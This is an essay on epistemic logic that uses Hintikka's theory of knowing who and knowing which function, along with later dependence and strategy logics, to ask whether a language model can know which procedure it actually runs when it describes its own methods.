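# Whether AI systems can know which procedure they use

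## The difference between knowing that a procedure exists and knowing which it is

One of the oldest distinctions in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge, is between knowing that something of a certain kind exists and knowing which thing it is. The distinction applies to procedures as well as to people and objects. Someone can be sure that some method turns given inputs into the right outputs without knowing what the method is. This matters in practice for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They add, translate and choose by methods that no programmer wrote down, and they readily produce descriptions of those methods when a user asks.

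### A program that nobody can identify

Mathematics has a clear example. Let f be the function that returns 1 for a whole number n if the decimal expansion of π contains n consecutive 7s somewhere, and returns 0 if it does not. A function is computable if some finite program gives its correct value for every input after finitely many steps. The function f is computable, even though a program that searches the digits of π for a thousand 7s in a row might never stop.

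Yet f is computable. A run of twelve 7s contains a run of eleven, so if f is 0 for some n, it is 0 for every larger n. If runs of every length occur, the program "return 1" computes f. If there is a longest run, let k be one more than its length. Then the program "return 1 if n is below k, otherwise return 0" computes f. All these programs are easy to write, and exactly one of them computes f, but the proof doesn't show which.

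Calculating more digits shortens the list from one end only. Zach (2005) reported in *Intuitionists need new examples* that ten consecutive 7s begin at the 22,869,046,249th digit, so k, if there is one, is at least 11. By the end of 2025, the record calculation had reached 314 trillion digits. If those digits behave like random ones, a run of fourteen 7s should start at about three places among them. Finding a longer run raises the minimum for k, but no finite stretch of digits can show whether k exists.

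The usual guess is that "return 1" is the right program. The reason, given in an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, is that an endless string of random digits contains 1,000 consecutive 7s with probability 1. This makes it a good guess but doesn't prove it, because no random process generates the digits of π. A proof that π is normal, meaning that every block of m digits appears with a long-run frequency of 1 in 10^m, would also prove the guess. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, used the 314 trillion digits in a calculation that needs random numbers and detected no bias, but they note that nobody has proved that π is normal. They wrote in August 2026, and the question about the 7s was still open in early December.

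The question remains open despite recent progress on related ones. *Irrationality exponent of π* (Cook, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that this exponent, a measure of how well fractions can approximate a number, is 2 for π, as it is for almost all real numbers. A long run of 7s very early in the expansion would put π unusually close to a fraction, so the theorem limits how early long runs can come, but it doesn't settle whether they occur. More modest questions about digits are also open. *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false* (Stephan, 2026) refutes an assumption behind one claimed proof that 0 and 1 are equally frequent in the binary expansion of √2, and nobody has another proof.

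Examples of this kind stop working once someone finds the answer. L. E. J. Brouwer and Arend Heyting, the leading figures of the intuitionist school in mathematics, used to ask whether the sequence 0123456789 occurs in π. Zach pointed out that it does, at the 17,387,594,880th digit. Another stock example was the function that returns 1 for every input if the Riemann hypothesis is true and 0 for every input if it is false. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026, written for the proof checker Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. So the program had always been "return 1", but people learned this only in November.

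Intuitionists would not accept the proof that f is computable. They hold that one may assert "either A or B" only with a proof of A or a proof of B, so for them f has no program until somebody produces one. The example depends on the standard mathematical definition, under which a function is computable if a program for it exists, even if nobody knows which program it is.

### Someone has the key

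The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka gave epistemic logic much of its present form in a 1962 book. In *Beyond knowing that*, Wang (2016) summarizes Hintikka's notion of knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. Logicians call all the ways things might be, as far as an agent *a* can tell, *a*'s epistemic alternatives, or more loosely the possible worlds that *a* cannot rule out. The agent knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true in all of them.

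In symbols, K_a p stands for "a knows that p". A model M consists of a set of worlds, a relation →_a that links each world to the worlds a cannot rule out there, and a specification of which basic facts hold in which world. Then:

M, s ⊨ K_a p if and only if M, t ⊨ p for every world t such that s →_a t.

The left side reads "at world s in model M, a knows that p". Hintikka required each world to be among its own alternatives, which guarantees that whatever a knows is true. He also required the relation to be transitive, so an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. Many applications also assume that an agent who does not know something knows that it doesn't. Both of these principles about self-knowledge are assumptions built into the logic. Philosophers dispute them, and we can't assume that they hold for a machine.

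Now suppose that Dora finds the office locked. She knows that either Ben or Carla took the key home, but not which, so she has two alternatives, one in which Ben has it and one in which Carla has it. Write H(x) for "x has the key" and ∃x for "there is an x such that". Somebody has the key in both alternatives, so K∃x H(x), "Dora knows that someone has the key", is true. But no one person has it in both, so ∃x K H(x), "there is someone who Dora knows has the key", is false. The formulas differ only in the order of K and ∃x. If a colleague then mentions seeing Ben leave with the key, Dora can rule out the alternative with Carla, and ∃x K H(x) becomes true.

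Philosophers call knowledge of the form K∃x *de dicto* (about what is said) and knowledge of the form ∃xK *de re* (about the thing). If p ranges over procedures, K∃p is existential knowledge, which is knowing that some procedure performs the task, and ∃pK is identifying knowledge, which is knowing of a particular procedure that it performs the task. Hintikka extended the pattern from persons to functions. People often ask questions to get from existential to identifying knowledge. A detective who asks "Who murdered b?" already knows that someone did. A user who asks a chatbot "How did you work that out?" likewise assumes that the chatbot worked it out somehow.

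The formula ∃x K H(x) raises a difficulty because it requires that one can identify the same person in different alternatives. Hintikka thought there was more than one way to do this, and that the meaning of "knowing who" depends on which way is used. In Wang's retelling, I may know who Bill is at a party in the sense that I can point at him across the room, or in the sense that I know he is the mayor, even if I can't find him in the crowd. Both are identifying knowledge, and a person can have either without the other.

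The π example has a further complication. The standard semantics makes an idealization called logical omniscience, in which an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If the answer about the 7s follows from the axioms of mathematics, an omniscient agent who knew the axioms would also know which program computes f, but real mathematicians do not. The semantics suits ordinary ignorance like Dora's better, because there the facts could have been otherwise.

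### One function, two procedures

In the π example, people do not know all the values of f. If they did, they could easily write a program to compute it. A different kind of ignorance arises with language models, and it can remain even when every value is available.

At least two procedures compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One keeps a running total, starting at 0 and adding 1, then 2, and so on up to n. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both return 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree on every other input, so they have the same extension, which is the full list of input-output pairs. The extension leaves out how the outputs are computed, and here the steps differ. For n = 100, the running total passes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and takes a hundred additions. The formula passes through 10,100 and takes the same few operations whatever n is. A machine that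 always got multiplication wrong would get the wrong answer from the formula but could still get the right one from the running total.

This pair also shows that "knowing the procedure" is ambiguous. A good student can know that the running total gives the right sums, and know the same of the formula. Both count as identifying knowledge in the sense defined above, but neither tells the student which procedure a particular calculator uses, or even which one the student used a moment ago. If R(p) stands for "p is the procedure that I run", then self-knowledge in the relevant sense is ∃p K R(p). Knowing of some p that it would produce the same outputs is easier, and the two kinds of knowledge can look alike from the outside.

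### Language models and their workings

A language model is a program that takes a text, split into short pieces (tokens), and computes how probable each possible next token is. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation is a very long series of arithmetic operations governed by numbers called weights, of which a large model has many billions. Training starts with random weights and automatically adjusts them, over enormous amounts of text, to improve the predictions. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and they change with every text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, and experimenters can use it to install a rule that they know in advance. Interpretability researchers try to work out the mechanism,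 the internal computation that causes the output. They record activations, hypothesize what a pattern of them does, then change the pattern and check whether the output changes as predicted.

In one sense, the developer knows which procedure a model runs, because the developer has the weights, and the weights together with the rules for multiplying and adding them are a complete program. But someone who asks how a model sums the numbers from 1 to 100 wants an answer like "it keeps a running total" or "it uses the formula", and a list of billions of numbers does not give one. Much like Dora, the developer is sure that there is an answer at that level but can't say what it is. Correct outputs don't reveal the answer either, because networks trained on the same task can learn different procedures.

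The model's own position is harder to describe, because "knowing one's procedure" may mean three different things. The least demanding is being able to carry out the procedure. A pocket calculator can do that, and few people would say that it knows anything. Philosophers disagree about how far skilled performance counts as knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts, and Jason Stanley later argued that it is. On either view, being able to add does not make one able to say how one adds.

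A system might also be able to pick out its procedure from alternatives. Given descriptions of the running total and the formula, it would do better than chance at choosing the one it uses. As with pointing at Bill across the room, the system could choose correctly even if it could not have come up with a description unaided. Stating the procedure requires more, because the system has to produce the description itself, without a list of candidates.

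A system can state a procedure without having the other abilities, even though stating seems the most advanced of them. Many schoolbooks describe adding column by column and carrying the tens, and a model trained on them can recite that method. The recitation would accurately describe how schoolchildren add, but whether it describes how the model adds depends on the model's mechanism, and the model might produce the same words whatever that mechanism was. A model could also pick out the right procedure without knowing which one it uses. If it always chose the most common textbook method, it would be right whenever it happened to use that method.

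When a model describes how it reached an output, it may have identified the procedure it ran, or it may only have described one that would have given the same output. To tell which, researchers need to know the procedure independently of the model's description, either by tracing it inside the network or by having trained the model to use it. They also need to check whether the description would have been different if the procedure had been.

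## Hintikka's logic of knowing a function

A true answer may not tell the person who asked what they need to know. Suppose a colleague tells Dora, who is still locked out of the office, that the last person to leave took the key. She has learned something true about who has the key, but she doesn't know whether Ben or Carla left last, so she doesn't know whom to call. Hintikka built a theory of questions around cases like this, then extended it from questions about people to questions about functions.

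### From "who?" to "which function?"

Hintikka (1989), in *Questioning as a Philosophical Method*, treated a question as a request for knowledge. He called the state of knowledge the questioner wants to reach the question's *desideratum*. For "Who is b?" the desideratum is "I know who b is", or ∃xK(b=x), which means that there is some person x such that b is x in every world I can't rule out. Hintikka had proposed this formula in his 1962 book, where he contrasted it with K∃x(b=x), which is true as long as I know that b is somebody or other.

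His main example in the 1989 essay is "Who killed Roger Ackroyd?", after the victim in an Agatha Christie novel. The desideratum is ∃xK(x killed Ackroyd). Suppose someone replies "d", a name or a description, and the reply is true and the questioner has good reason to accept it, so she knows that d killed Ackroyd. If d is "the owner of the muddy boots", this may not help her much. The owner of the boots is the killer in every world she can't rule out, but the boots may belong to different people in different worlds.

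She lacks ∃xK(d=x), or "I know who d is", which Hintikka called the conclusiveness condition. When it holds, the desideratum follows in one step, because if d is the same person x in all the worlds, and d is the killer in all of them, then x is the killer in all of them. The step fails without the condition. In Wang's example, answering "Who gave the first speech?" with "The first speaker" can never satisfy the condition by itself.

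According to Hintikka, the questioner need not know who d is before receiving the answer. A good reply gives a true answer and supplies whatever else the questioner needs to know whom it refers to. This is his solution to the condition's apparent circularity, which is that only people who already knew the answer could receive one. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, the title character raises a similar puzzle about how anyone can search for what they don't know.

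Hintikka added in *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution* that referring to the right individual is a matter of fact, while identifying that individual is "essentially a matter of meaning". His example is "Who murdered Trotsky?", but the history of that case counts against him. Trotsky's guards seized the killer on the spot in August 1940. He called himself Jacques Mornard, and investigators did not establish until 1950 that he was a Spanish communist named Ramón Mercader. They lacked facts about the man that an explanation of what the name "Mornard" meant would not have supplied.

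In his later work, Hintikka wrote the desideratum with a slash. K(∃x)M(x,t) means that I know that someone murdered Trotsky, and x may be a different person in each world. In K(∃x/K)M(x,t), the slash makes the choice of x independent of K, so the same person has to be the murderer in every world. The slashed formula is true exactly when ∃xK M(x,t) is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) explains the slash with a game in which one player defends a sentence and the other attacks it. The attacker chooses a value for each "for all", the defender chooses a value for each "there is", and the sentence is true if the defender has a strategy that always wins. K amounts to "for all worlds that the agent can't rule out", so the attacker picks the world. The slash means that the defender must choose without knowing which world the attacker picked.

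For a simple "who" question the slash is only another way of writing the same thing. It was meant for questions whose answer depends on something else. If I ask how to follow a rule, I want to know what to do at each stage. Let A(x,y) stand for "at stage x the right action is y" or, when the rule is a function, "the right output for input x is y". The desideratum is then:

K(∀x)(∃y/K)A(x,y)

Here y may vary with x, but not with the world. Hintikka explains that at each stage there is an action that the agent knows she should do. A winning strategy for the defender is a function that maps each x to a suitable y, so the same requirement can be written as ∃fK(∀x)A(x,f(x)). Wang reports an everyday example from Hintikka, "I know whom every young mother should trust", said by someone who means the young mother's own mother. The speaker need not have any particular grandmother in mind, but knows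 a function that maps each young mother to the right person.

A reply to such a question names a function g, and if the questioner accepts it she can truly say K(∀x)A(x,g(x)). The conclusiveness condition is that g has to be a function she knows, in the sense that some one function f is what g stands for in every world:

K(∃f/K)(∀x)(g(x)=f(x))

The reasoning is the same as in the murder case. If g(x) is the right output in every world, and g is the same function f in every world, then f(x) is the right output in every world. The two kinds of question match line by line. The presupposition, which the questioner must know before she can sensibly ask, is the desideratum without the slash.

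| | Who murdered Trotsky? | Which output goes with each input? |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | K(∃x)M(x,t) | K(∀x)(∃y)A(x,y) |
| Desideratum | K(∃x/K)M(x,t) | K(∀x)(∃y/K)A(x,y) |
| Reply | K M(b,t) | K(∀x)A(x,g(x)) |
| Conclusiveness condition | K(∃x/K)(b=x) | K(∃f/K)(∀x)(g(x)=f(x)) |

### Two functions that agree on one input

An agent can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. For example, an agent may know that a single function fixes the right output for every whole number, and that the right output for 2 is 4, but be unable to rule out either of two worlds. In world 1 the function is f(x)=x+2, and in world 2 it is f(x)=2x. Both functions give 4 for the input 2, but they differ on every other input.

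The agent knows the output for 2, because A(2,4) is true in both worlds. It also knows that some function gives the right output for every input, so K∃f(∀x)A(x,f(x)) is true. But for the input 3, the right output is 5 in world 1 and 6 in world 2. No single output is right in both worlds, so ∃fK(∀x)A(x,f(x)) is false. The agent therefore has existential knowledge of the function but not identifying knowledge, even though it knows one of the outputs.

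In the game for the version with the slash, the attacker can pick the input 3 and either world. The defender can't see which world it is and so has no strategy that always wins. The attacker has no such strategy either, because the defender might guess right. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that sentences of this sort are neither true nor false under the rules of the game. To say that the agent doesn't know the function, we therefore need an ordinary "it is not true that", which is weaker than showing that the attacker has a strategy that always wins.

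Suppose next that the function is the one the agent itself computes, so A(x,y) now means "I return y for input x". When asked which function it computes, the agent replies "the function I compute". Call this function g. It is x+2 in world 1, where the agent returns x+2, and 2x in world 2, where the agent returns 2x. So (∀x)A(x,g(x)) is true in both worlds, and the agent knows it. But K(∀x)A(x,g(x)) is trivial, because g stands for whatever function matches the agent's outputs, and so the formula would remain true if we added more worlds with other functions.

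The conclusiveness condition fails here because it requires one function f that agrees with g in both worlds, and such an f would have to return both 5 and 6 for the input 3. The agent knows that its reply is true, but the reply doesn't identify the function. Few people would think that "the function I compute" identifies a function, but "the function my training gave me" and "my usual method" sound more informative and can fail in the same way.

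In this example, the agent needs only one test to learn which function g is. If it runs itself on the input 3 and sees that it returns 6, it can rule out world 1. Then g is 2x in every remaining world, and the conclusiveness condition holds.

### Having the whole curve

Hintikka thought that someone could run any number of such tests and still be ignorant in a different way. He took the case of an experimental scientist who varies one quantity, x, measures another, y, and wants to know how y depends on x. Her results are points on graph paper, which in the ideal case join up into a complete curve. According to Hintikka, she may have the entire curve and still not know how y depends on x, because she may not know which mathematical function the curve represents. Looking at it "until you are blue in the face", as he put it, may not help. More measurements or more accurate ones would not help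 either, though manipulating formulas might. He called this the Lorelei problem, after a poem by Heinrich Heine that begins "I do not know what it is supposed to mean".

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia makes the idea concrete. The kinetic energy of a moving body depends on its mass and speed, but not on which body it is. In slash notation:

(∀b)(∀m)(∀v)(∃e/∀b)(if b has mass m and speed v, its kinetic energy e is ½mv²)

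In logic, a Skolem function supplies the choices for a "there is". The only Skolem function for e in this sentence is the physical law itself. A physicist with a perfect chart of energies for all masses and speeds would have this function as a set of points, but she might still fail to see that it is ½mv².

This is plausible as a description of scientific work, but Hintikka's formula doesn't express it. He wrote that the g in a reply is a function in the set-theoretic sense, a class of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs. If f also ranges over classes of pairs, the conclusiveness condition is true as soon as g contains the same pairs in every world the agent can't rule out, which is the case once the agent knows every value. So the physicist with the perfect chart already satisfies the condition, although Hintikka introduced the Lorelei problem to describe what she still lacks.

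The trouble comes from treating knowledge as having ruled out the alternatives. The agent with two functions still had an alternative to rule out, but the physicist has none, since a given set of points is the graph of ½mv² in every possible world or in none. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, which Hintikka acknowledges in his 1989 essay. In a 1975 paper, he had proposed adding impossible worlds whose impossibility the agent can't detect. With such worlds the formula could fail for the physicist, but one would still need to specify which of them a particular physicist can't rule out, because the formula doesn't.

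### Following a rule without thinking about it

Hintikka believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein had encountered the Lorelei problem in the 1930s but lacked the logic to state it. Wittgenstein wanted to know how being guided by a rule differs from merely acting in accordance with it. He imagined a community whose members use colour words only by comparing objects with the samples on a chart. The rule's role is clear in that case, because people look at the chart. But most people who follow a rule consult nothing, and often they aren't thinking of the rule. On Hintikka's reading, Wittgenstein struggled with this over 24 manuscript pages in late May 1940, then gave up and was content to say that people react to signs as their training and the customs of their community have taught them.

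Hintikka thought Wittgenstein was drawing a conceptual distinction, whereas Saul Kripke and many later commentators take Wittgenstein's problem to concern what the rule-follower knows or is aware of. Hintikka granted that people often recognize a rule easily, and that any mathematics student can see how the sequence 314159… continues. But on his reading, even someone who acted in accordance with a rule forever would not thereby have identified the function.

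The weak point of this interpretation is the step from guidance to identification. Hintikka observed that "guide", "determine" and "influence" all express functional dependence, and concluded that asking how a rule guides an action is asking what the function is. But guidance also concerns what causes the action, which is why W. V. Quine separated behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. A chart can guide someone who could not describe it from memory, and a spectator can identify a rule that had no part in producing the behaviour.

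Hintikka's own proposal doesn't depend on whether he was right about Wittgenstein. He contrasted automatic rule-following with what he called informed rule-following. An informed rule-follower doesn't have to be aware of the rule while using it, but must be able to identify it when needed. Hintikka's example is someone who is multiplying half automatically and hesitates over seven times six. She reasons that five times six is thirty and two times six is twelve, so the answer is forty-two, and then goes back to calculating without thinking. Someone reading aloud in a foreign language may likewise stop at an unusual combination of letters and recall the rule for pronouncing it. By this standard, a pocket calculator acts in accordance with the rules of arithmetic but doesn't follow them in the full sense.

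The proposal is right not to require constant awareness, since otherwise hardly anyone would count as following a rule. But in the multiplication example, the person splits seven into five and two when she hesitates. Otherwise she presumably recalls the answer from the multiplication table, which is a different procedure. Her check is good evidence that she knows which function multiplication is, because she can work out one of its values from others, but it is no evidence that she knows how she normally arrives at forty-two. She could pass Hintikka's test and still be wrong about that, and so could a language model that justifies an answer by a correct calculation.

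### The same thing in different worlds

All these formulas assume that one can speak of the same person, or the same function, in different worlds. Quine thought this assumption made formulas like ∃xK(…x…) illegitimate. Normally, a true sentence stays true when we swap one name of a thing for another, but it may not when the name comes after "knows that". Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, yet the Babylonians knew that Hesperus is Hesperus without knowing that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Quine argued that if the truth of a knowledge claim depends on which name we use, it makes no sense to ask whether the claim is true of the thing itself.

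Functions raise the same problem. A pupil may know that she is adding the whole numbers from 1 to n without knowing that she is computing n(n+1)/2, although both expressions stand for the same set of input-output pairs.

Hintikka replied that we can't do without such formulas and that they need not mislead us if we specify which individuals in different worlds count as the same. He pictured these identifications as lines running from world to world, which he called world-lines. A name can replace x in ∃xK(…x…) only if the individuals it refers to in all the worlds the agent can't rule out lie on one line, which is the conclusiveness condition. We can draw the lines in more than one way, which explains the two senses of knowing who Bill is at the party.

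The slash doesn't remove the need for such lines, because (∃x/K) means that the same x must work in every world, and someone still has to decide what counts as the same x. Hendricks, in a review of *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka's 2007 collection of essays, says the notation avoids both ambiguities of scope and problems of identity across worlds, but it avoids only the ambiguities of scope.

How to decide depends partly on what the questioner wants to know. Hintikka remarked in 1962 that the criteria for knowing who somebody is "are highly variable". Aloni, in *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic*, built this variability into the logic. In her example, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades lie face down in front of you, and you don't know which is which. You win $10 if you choose the Ace of Hearts and lose $10 if you choose the Ace of Spades. If someone asks which card wins because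 they want to learn the rules of the game, you know the answer is the Ace of Hearts. But if they ask because they want to win, you don't know which card wins, since you can't tell them whether to take the one on the left or the one on the right.

Aloni represents a way of identifying things as a conceptual cover, which is a set of concepts such that, in every world, each thing falls under exactly one of them. Both {the card on the left, the card on the right} and {the Ace of Hearts, the Ace of Spades} are covers. A mixed set like {the card on the left, the Ace of Spades} is not, because the card on the left might be the Ace of Spades, and then that card would be counted twice and the other left out. In her logic, "you know which card is the winning card" is false relative to the cover by position and true relative to the cover by suit. This also lets her answer Quine's puzzle about Ralph,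 who takes the man in the brown hat for a spy and the man at the beach for a pillar of the community, unaware that both are Bernard Ortcutt. Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy relative to one way of identifying him but not the other, and his beliefs are still consistent.

The card game has a third cover, {the winning card, the losing card}. Relative to this cover, everybody trivially knows which card is the winning card, because "the winning card" counts as an answer. Aloni's logic allows this cover, but she relies on the norms of conversation to exclude it, since nobody would ask a question to get that answer.

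The agent that computes x+2 or 2x failed the conclusiveness condition with its reply, "the function I compute", because we identified functions by their values. The reply would pass if we allowed "the function I compute" as one of the concepts in the cover. So Hintikka's condition separates empty answers from informative ones only after someone has decided how to tell functions apart, and that depends on the purpose of the question. An engineer who wants to run a copy of a language model may be satisfied with the name of the file that holds its weights, but someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes will not be. A claim that a system knows its own procedure is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies how procedures are to be identified.

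### Sets of pairs and methods

The variable f causes another difficulty. In first-order logic, variables such as x range over individuals, like people or numbers. Second-order logic adds variables that range over functions and properties of individuals, and many philosophers doubt that we should assume such entities exist. Hintikka shared some of these doubts and used the slash to avoid function variables. The only variables in K(∀x)(∃y/K)A(x,y) are x and y, which range over individuals. When the inputs are the same in every world, as the whole numbers are, the slash is unnecessary, because (∀x)(∃y)K A(x,y) is true in the same cases. The slash is more useful when the agent may not know which individuals there are. Later logicians went further and introduced an operator for dependence itself.

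Hintikka called the resulting system second-generation epistemic logic. In *A Second-Generation Epistemic Logic and its General Significance* (Hintikka, 2012), an essay first published in 2003, he complained that philosophers had given the most promising applications of epistemic logic only lukewarm attention.

It is doubtful whether the slash eliminates second-order entities. A sentence with a slash is defined as true when a winning strategy exists, and a strategy is a set of functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the logic has the same expressive power as the part of second-order logic that begins with "there are functions such that", and it has no complete system of axioms. The slash also keeps functions out of only the desideratum, since the conclusiveness condition still begins with (∃f/K), where f is a function.

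Link (2019), in *Hintikka and the Functions of Logic*, criticizes Hintikka on this ground. Link finds a tension in Hintikka's presupposition that Skolem functions extend logic itself, although they affect both what there is and what we know. Hintikka claimed to have resolved the tension by "reconstructing constructivism". Constructivists, including intuitionists, hold that a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it, and Hintikka recast their concerns as concerns about what mathematicians know. Link finds this solution not entirely satisfactory once the line between first-order and second-order logic has collapsed, but he thinks it sheds light on Hintikka's analysis of concepts.

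For someone interested in procedures, the more serious problem is that the existence of a Skolem function doesn't guarantee that anyone could have a method for computing it. There are more functions from whole numbers to whole numbers than there are finite programs, so most of these functions have no program.

A dispute about the axiom of choice depends on the same point. In the form that Hintikka preferred, the axiom states that if for every x there is a y such that C(x,y), then there is a function f such that C(x,f(x)) for every x. He considered this obviously true, and thought that the constructivists who rejected it had failed to distinguish knowing that from knowing what. *Hintikka's Take on the Axiom of Choice and the Constructivist Challenge* (Jovanović 2013) compares his position with that of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, in whose constructive type theory a function is a method.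 The axiom can then be proved, because a proof that for every x there is a suitable y is itself a method that takes any x and produces a y together with a proof of C(x,y). The function f is the part of this method that produces y.

The proof no longer works if f must also satisfy extensionality, which requires it to return equal outputs whenever two inputs count as equal, even if they are described differently. With this requirement, the axiom implies that every statement is either true or false, which constructivists do not accept. Jovanović concludes that constructivists can accept Hintikka's version, but only if its functions are methods, whereas Hintikka seems to have assumed the extensional functions that classical mathematics needs. Hintikka's account of the Lorelei problem has the same flaw, because he defined functions as sets of pairs when the account needed them to be more than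 that.

A set-theoretic f can't represent a procedure, as a small change to the earlier example shows. Suppose the agent has tested itself thoroughly and knows that it returns 2x for every x. It still can't rule out either a world in which it multiplies x by 2 or a world in which it adds x to itself. The function g is now the same set of pairs in both worlds, so the conclusiveness condition holds, but the agent doesn't know how it doubles a number. Aloni's covers would not help as long as they cover sets of pairs. "The function that one computes by multiplying by 2" and "the function that one computes by adding x to itself" pick out the same set in every world, so in her logic they are one concept.

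The remedy is to return to ∃pK R(p), the earlier formula for knowing which procedure one runs, and let p range over programs. The two ways of doubling are different programs, so the formula is false in this example, as it should be. Programs are also finite texts that can be numbered, so p in effect ranges over whole numbers, which removes much of the worry about second-order entities.

But programs differ in too many ways for each one to count as a separate procedure. Renaming a variable changes a program's text, but nobody would call the result a new way of doubling. Users of epistemic logic therefore have to decide which differences between programs matter before they can ask whether an agent knows which procedure it uses, because the logic itself doesn't determine this.

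## Logics of dependence, know-how and one's own strategy

Hintikka analysed "knowing who" and "knowing which function" with quantifiers, which drew him into disputes about what counts as the same thing in different worlds. Many later logicians have taken a shortcut by treating a phrase such as "knows the value of" as a single operator that includes the quantifier, and then working out its rules. They have built such operators for dependence between quantities, strategies in games and know-how. Most of these operators don't specify which method an agent is actually using, and the few logics that can express this usually assume the answer.

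### Knowing a value and knowing a dependence

Jan Plaza introduced one of the first such operators, Kv, in 1989. Let W be the set of worlds that the agent can't rule out, and let V(w,d) be the value of the variable d in world w. Then:

Kv(d) is true if and only if there is a value x such that V(w,d) = x for every w in W.

Kv(d) abbreviates Hintikka's ∃xK(d=x). Someone satisfies Kv(password) if she knows her password, but not if she knows only that it has four digits, because the password then differs across the worlds she considers possible.

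A shopper may know that apples cost £3 a kilo without knowing what her bag weighs or what she will pay. Kv can't express this knowledge, which is about how one value depends on another. Ding (2018), in *Epistemic Logic with Functional Dependency Operator*, added the operator Kf for this purpose. Its definition uses a set F of functions that the agent considers possible from the start:

Kf(C,d) is true if and only if there is a function f in F such that V(w,d) = f(V(w,C)) for every w in W.

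Here C is a finite set of variables and V(w,C) is the list of their values in w. In the shopper's case, C contains only the weight, d is the price, and f multiplies by 3. Ding's basic system has three axioms for the operator:

- PROJ: Kf(C,c), whenever c is in C.
- TRAN: if Kf(C,d) for every d in D, and Kf(D,e), then Kf(C,e).
- VF: if Kv(c) for every c in C, and Kf(C,d), then Kv(d).

PROJ states that the agent knows that the weight depends on itself. It holds as long as F includes the functions that return one of their inputs. TRAN states that if the agent knows that the price depends on the weight and the tax depends on the price, then she knows that the tax depends on the weight, provided that F also contains the function that applies one rule after the other. VF takes the agent from known dependences to known values. Once the shopper weighs her bag and sees that it holds 2 kilos, she knows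 that she will pay £6.

How hard Kf is to satisfy depends on F. If F contains every function, Kf(C,d) requires only functionality, meaning that any two worlds in W that agree on C also agree on d. Functionality is necessary because a function can't return two outputs for one input. It is also sufficient, because each list of C-values that occurs in W then goes with only one value of d. A function that maps each of these lists to its value of d, with arbitrary outputs for all other inputs, gives d in every world, and F contains it because F contains every function.

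Alexandru Baltag's 2016 operator for knowing a dependence and Jouko Väänänen's dependence logic both use only this test. The test is enough for someone who cares about dependences only as a way to find out values, because it guarantees that she would know d if she learned C. But it also makes the axiom Kv(d) → Kf(C,d) true, which Ding calls EXT. Under this axiom, an agent who knows the value of d also knows that d depends on C, whatever C is.

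In one of Ding's two examples of what goes wrong, an agent receives an encrypted message d and sees that it is 0, but she knows nothing about the original message c. For all she knows, c could be any number, and d is 0 in every case. The worlds pass the test because d never varies. The function that connects c with d returns 0 for every message, and nobody encrypts messages that way, since the recipient could never recover them. If F contains only plausible encryption functions, Kf(c,d) is false, as it should be.

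His other example is an argument that EXT makes valid: I know the colour of my hair, so I know that the colour of my hair functionally depends on the number of fingers I have. The argument again relies on a constant function, which one could again remove from F. But Ding thinks the underlying problem is that once I know my hair colour, my model has no worlds in which it is different, so the model can't represent the colour changing while the number of fingers stays the same. He suggests requiring the function to work in a wider range of situations, such as the past and future or the ways things could have been. If I had brown hair last year and have red hair now, and had ten fingers throughout, no function from the number of fingers to hair colour gives the right colour in both years.

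In *Epistemic Logic with Partial Dependency Operator*, Xinyu Wang (2019) similarly judged dependence over all worlds with the same physical laws. In one example, an experimenter sets x and measures z, while an error that she can't observe takes one of two values. She gets z = 1 when x = 1 and z = 2 when x = 2, but the error could account for the difference. Then she tries x = 3 and gets z = 3. At least two of the three experiments must have had the same error, so the change in x must explain the difference between those two. She now knows that z depends on x, but her knowledge of the function is existential, because she still can't say which function relates them.

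### Several functions at once

Only one value can make Kv(d) true, because a variable has only one value in any world, but Ding points out that several functions can make Kf(C,d) true at the same time. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which can't tell whether it computes x+2 or 2x, considers only the input 2, for which it knows the output is 4. Both functions give 4, so if F contains them, Kf is true even though the agent doesn't know which one it computes. Once it also considers the input 3, on which they differ, Kf becomes false.

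One defense of the definition is that the candidates agree on every input the agent considers possible, so an agent who cares only about those inputs may treat the candidates as equivalent. This is reasonable for the shopper, but not for someone who wants to know what a system will do with inputs it hasn't received. Ding also proposes a stricter interpretation, under which the agent knows the dependence only if her information leaves exactly one function in F, or almost exactly one. He doesn't work this out formally, but suggests that it would need an operator that counts the candidates or one that tracks their probabilities.

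This is closer to what people mean by knowing which function it is, but whether the answer is unique still depends on F. If F contains only functions that add an even number, then observing that 2 goes to 4 is enough to single out x+2. If F also contains doubling and all combinations of the two operations, then x+2 and 2x both fit. So an agent could come to know the function just because it considered fewer possibilities.

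The members of F, like Hintikka's functions, are sets of input-output pairs, so an agent that had narrowed F down to one function might still not know how it computes that function.

### Having a winning strategy without knowing which

In game logics, a strategy specifies what to do in each situation that may come up. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ means that agent i has a strategy that brings about φ whatever the other agents do. Its extension ATEL adds knowledge operators, so K_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ means that i knows it has such a strategy.

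A toy game in Belardinelli's *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) shows why this may not help the agent. Player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and then player B chooses 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if they differ. B knows that she has a winning move, since 1 beats 0 and 0 beats 1, but she doesn't know which move it is. With X for "at the next step", Belardinelli writes the first claim as ∀x_A X K_B ∃y_B X win_B, where x_A and y_B stand for strategies of A and B. The second claim is the negation of the same formula with K_B and ∃y_B swapped, the same difference in order as in the example of Dora and the key.

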